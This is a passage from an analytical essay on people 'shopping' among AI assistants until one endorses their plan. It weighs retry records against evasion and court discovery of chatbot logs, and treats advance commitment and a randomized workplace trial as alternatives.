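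Clinical trials offer a clearer comparison over time. Researchers who measure many outcomes can report the one that came out well, so registries now ask them to name the main outcome before the results are known. In a 2015 study, Kaplan and Irvin examined large heart-disease trials funded by a US government institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 reported a significant benefit on the main outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 published later, when researchers had to register in advance. Treatments and other things also changed over those years, but the drop is what one would expect if researchers had previously chosen outcomes after seeing the results.

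The closest measured parallel is with patients who visit several doctors to get more opioid painkillers. American states built prescription databases so that doctors could see what others had prescribed. *The Effect of Prescription Drug Monitoring Programs on Opioid Utilization in Medicare* (Buchmueller and Carey, 2017) found that these databases reduced signs of misuse only in states that required doctors to consult them. NBER's *Do Drug Monitoring Programs Reduce the Misuse of Opioids?* reports that only a small share of doctors looked up patients' histories voluntarily.

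Even where states required it, the reductions were moderate. Health Data Management's *Prescription databases can play a role in reducing opioid abuse* reports that the number of patients with opioid prescriptions from five or more doctors fell by 8%, and the share using five or more pharmacies fell by 16%. MDedge's *Monitoring Programs Cut Down on Doctor Shopping* describes a separate analysis of national surveys, in which the odds of having multiple prescribers were 80% lower. The studies used different data and measures, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but a gap that wide is a reason not to apply either number to AI advice.

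The result about compulsory checks is more useful. It suggests that a retry record behind a link might change very little, because husbands and boards would seldom open it. They would be more likely to notice a line at the top of the shared answer, such as "third attempt; the first two advised against it".

### Getting round the record

Buchmueller and Carey acknowledged that some patients may have responded to the stricter databases by crossing state lines. Switching AI assistants is easier. If the woman got two refusals from one company's assistant and then a "yes" from another's, the second company's record would accurately show one attempt. Her husband would raise his estimate to 73%, whereas without any record he would have kept it at 60%. An incomplete record can therefore mislead him more than no record, unless it is clearly labelled as covering one account with one provider.

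Providers could pool their logs, as the states did within their borders, but that would create a central file of people's questions about their health, marriages and money. The opioid databases track a dangerous and tightly controlled drug, and it would be hard to justify the same treatment for questions about bakeries. Within an organisation, a board could take the more proportionate step of accepting AI assessments only from an approved tool that attaches its own history. Employees could still test wordings on their phones until they found one that worked, so this would make shopping for advice more work but wouldn't prevent it.

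Rewording also makes retries hard to recognise. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 questions reword an earlier one. Software that caught 90% of these, and wrongly linked 5% of the rest to an earlier question, would link 45 real retries and about 48 unrelated questions. If users could remove the wrong links, they could also remove the links to real retries.

A visible count might also discourage people who have good reasons to ask again. Kentucky's requirement to check the opioid database reduced prescriptions to patients with a history of doctor shopping, but according to *How Well Do Doctors Know Their Patients?* it also reduced them for patients who needed opioids only once. Some of those patients may have been better off without the drugs. The harm is clearer when someone is discouraged from getting a second opinion. The neighbour who asks three times and goes with the majority would judge 84%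 of plans correctly if the answers were independent, compared with 75% if he asked once. If he stopped after one answer because he was embarrassed by the prospect of a label reading "3 attempts", the record would make his decisions worse.

Showing how the answers divided would be fairer to him than showing only how many he requested. The label could also show whether he had planned to ask for three answers. Neither change would help someone who doesn't want her husband to know she was unsure.

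### Whether a court can demand the chats

A fuller record also gives other people more to demand in a lawsuit. Slashdot's *Chatbot Conversations Can Become Evidence in Court* (2026) relays a Washington Post report that lawsuits have made public the private chatbot conversations of a growing number of Americans. US courts are mostly applying existing evidence rules rather than writing special ones for AI, according to the law firm Baker Botts' *Are Your Conversations With Claude Discoverable?* (2026).

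Deleting a chat may not remove it. In May 2025 a judge in a copyright case ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs it would otherwise have deleted, even when users had asked it to delete them. A higher judge upheld the order, according to Katten. In January 2026 a court in the same litigation found that users don't have substantial privacy interests in conversations that they voluntarily share with an AI platform and that the platform keeps in the normal course of business.

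The best-known ruling on an individual's AI chats came in February 2026. Bradley Heppner, an executive accused of defrauding investors, had used Claude to prepare reports on his possible defence, and FBI agents seized about 31 documents recording the exchanges. Rakoff (2026) ruled in *United States v. Heppner* that prosecutors could read them. Claude is not a lawyer, Heppner's lawyers hadn't told him to use it, and Anthropic's privacy policy allowed the company to disclose users' data to third parties, so Heppner could not expect confidentiality.

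Other courts have given people preparing for a lawsuit more protection. In June 2026 a Texas judge let a company's principal withhold most of his ChatGPT conversations, even though he wasn't a lawyer. National Law Review's *Everything’s Bigger in Texas, Including Work Product Protection for AI Chats* explains that the Texas rule covers material prepared "by or for a party". The judge also found that typing material into ChatGPT didn't forfeit this protection, following federal rulings from Michigan and Colorado under which people lose it only by disclosing material to an opponent or making an opponent much more likely to get it.

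Judges have also disagreed about whether experts must disclose their prompts. In May 2026 a Connecticut judge ordered a climate historian to hand over the prompts that she and her assistant used to select relevant documents, according to Mayer Brown (2026). In September a Nevada judge protected the questions that an expert on police conduct typed into ChatGPT, but required him to produce the case summaries it returned. National Law Review's *An Expert’s AI History Is Not an Open Book* reconciles the rulings by arguing that the historian's prompts were part of her method for selecting documents, while the police expert's revealed his thinking about the case.

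Authors who sued OpenAI for copyright infringement quoted ChatGPT's answers in their complaint, and OpenAI objected that these were "cherry-picked", Bloomberg Law reports. A magistrate judge ordered the authors to produce the results that hadn't helped them. A district judge reversed this in August 2024 because lawyers had written the prompts, which revealed their thinking. McGuireWoods (2024) notes that the authors gave up protection only for the prompts they had relied on. In 2025 a court reached a similar result for music publishers suing Anthropic. Lawyers may therefore be able to show a court their successful prompts and withhold the failures, which a retry record is supposed to prevent.

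Someone asking about a bakery isn't preparing for a lawsuit, so these protections probably wouldn't apply to her. An opponent would still have to show that her chats were relevant, but they might be if she went bankrupt or divorced. A single, orderly record showing that an assistant had warned her twice would then be more damaging than scattered chats. Gunderson Dettmer's *Client Insight* (2026) warns that companies' AI chats have already been quoted in court as evidence of knowledge and motive. That prospect might make an executive take a refusal more seriously, but it might equally make him stop asking, or delete the chat as Krafton's chief executive did.

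A provider could reduce the exposure by storing only a number, the time and a cryptographic fingerprint for each attempt. The fingerprint is a short code computed from the text and a random value, and nobody could feasibly work back from it to the text. The text itself would stay on the user's device. If she shared her answers, her husband's software could recompute the codes and check that no attempt was missing. A court could still order her to produce the text, but the provider would have no copy to hand over.

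### Committing in advance

The woman could avoid much of this by agreeing on a procedure with her husband before she asks anything. They might write the question together, choose three assistants, and decide that both will read every answer. If the assistants are like the one in the table and answer independently, the probability that the plan is good would be 95% if all three endorse it, 67% if two do, 18% if one does and 2% if none do.

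Committing in advance doesn't make the answers worth more, because a complete record of the same three answers to the same question would give the same figures. But it stops her from changing the question or the assistant because she disliked an answer. It also requires no log of anything else she asked, and a husband who helped write the question doesn't need software to know what it was.

Committing to a question beforehand has weaknesses that keeping a record doesn't. The question can still be slanted, especially if both of them want the bakery. The first answer may also reveal that they left out something important, such as the cost of a lease. They should then be free to correct the question, as long as they put the new version to all three assistants and keep the old answers. And if she writes the plan alone, she can try several questions in private and commit to the one that worked,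 just as a researcher can register a study after seeing the data. Somebody else therefore needs to receive the plan before the first answer arrives.

On a board, the person making a proposal would submit the question to the secretary. The secretary would invite an opponent of the proposal to edit the question, then run it on the chosen models and circulate everything. This takes more effort than keeping a log, which is a reason to save it for decisions that are hard to undo.

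### A trial in a workplace

A company whose employees attach AI assessments to spending proposals could test whether recording retries helps. Researchers would randomly assign teams to four groups. The first would attach answers as they do now, the second would add a link to the full history, and the third would show the number of answers for and against at the top. The fourth would submit their question and choice of models in advance. With employees' consent, the researchers would log attempts in all four groups, so that being observed by researchers couldn't explain a difference between them.

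The main outcome would be the share of all proposals that cite an endorsement and leave out a refusal. Counting only the proposals whose authors had received a refusal would be a mistake, because a record might change how many people ask again. If the share was 15% without a record and 10% with one, the researchers would need about 1,000 proposals in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That assumes ten proposals per team and a correlation of 0.05 between proposals from the same team, since teammates tend to behave alike.

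Comparing the link with the displayed count would show whether disclosure works when nobody has to look at it. Reviewers who didn't know which group each proposal came from could rate the proposals, to see whether managers approved fewer weak ones. An anonymous survey could cover assistants used at home, since a fall in recorded retries might only mean that people were retrying on their phones instead.

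The researchers should also report separately how often employees asked again after refusals and after endorsements. If retries fell from 30% to 15% after refusals and stayed at 10% after endorsements, the retry ratio would drop from 3 to 1.5, which would suggest less shopping. If retries halved after both, the ratio would still be 3, and the record would have discouraged second opinions as much as shopping.
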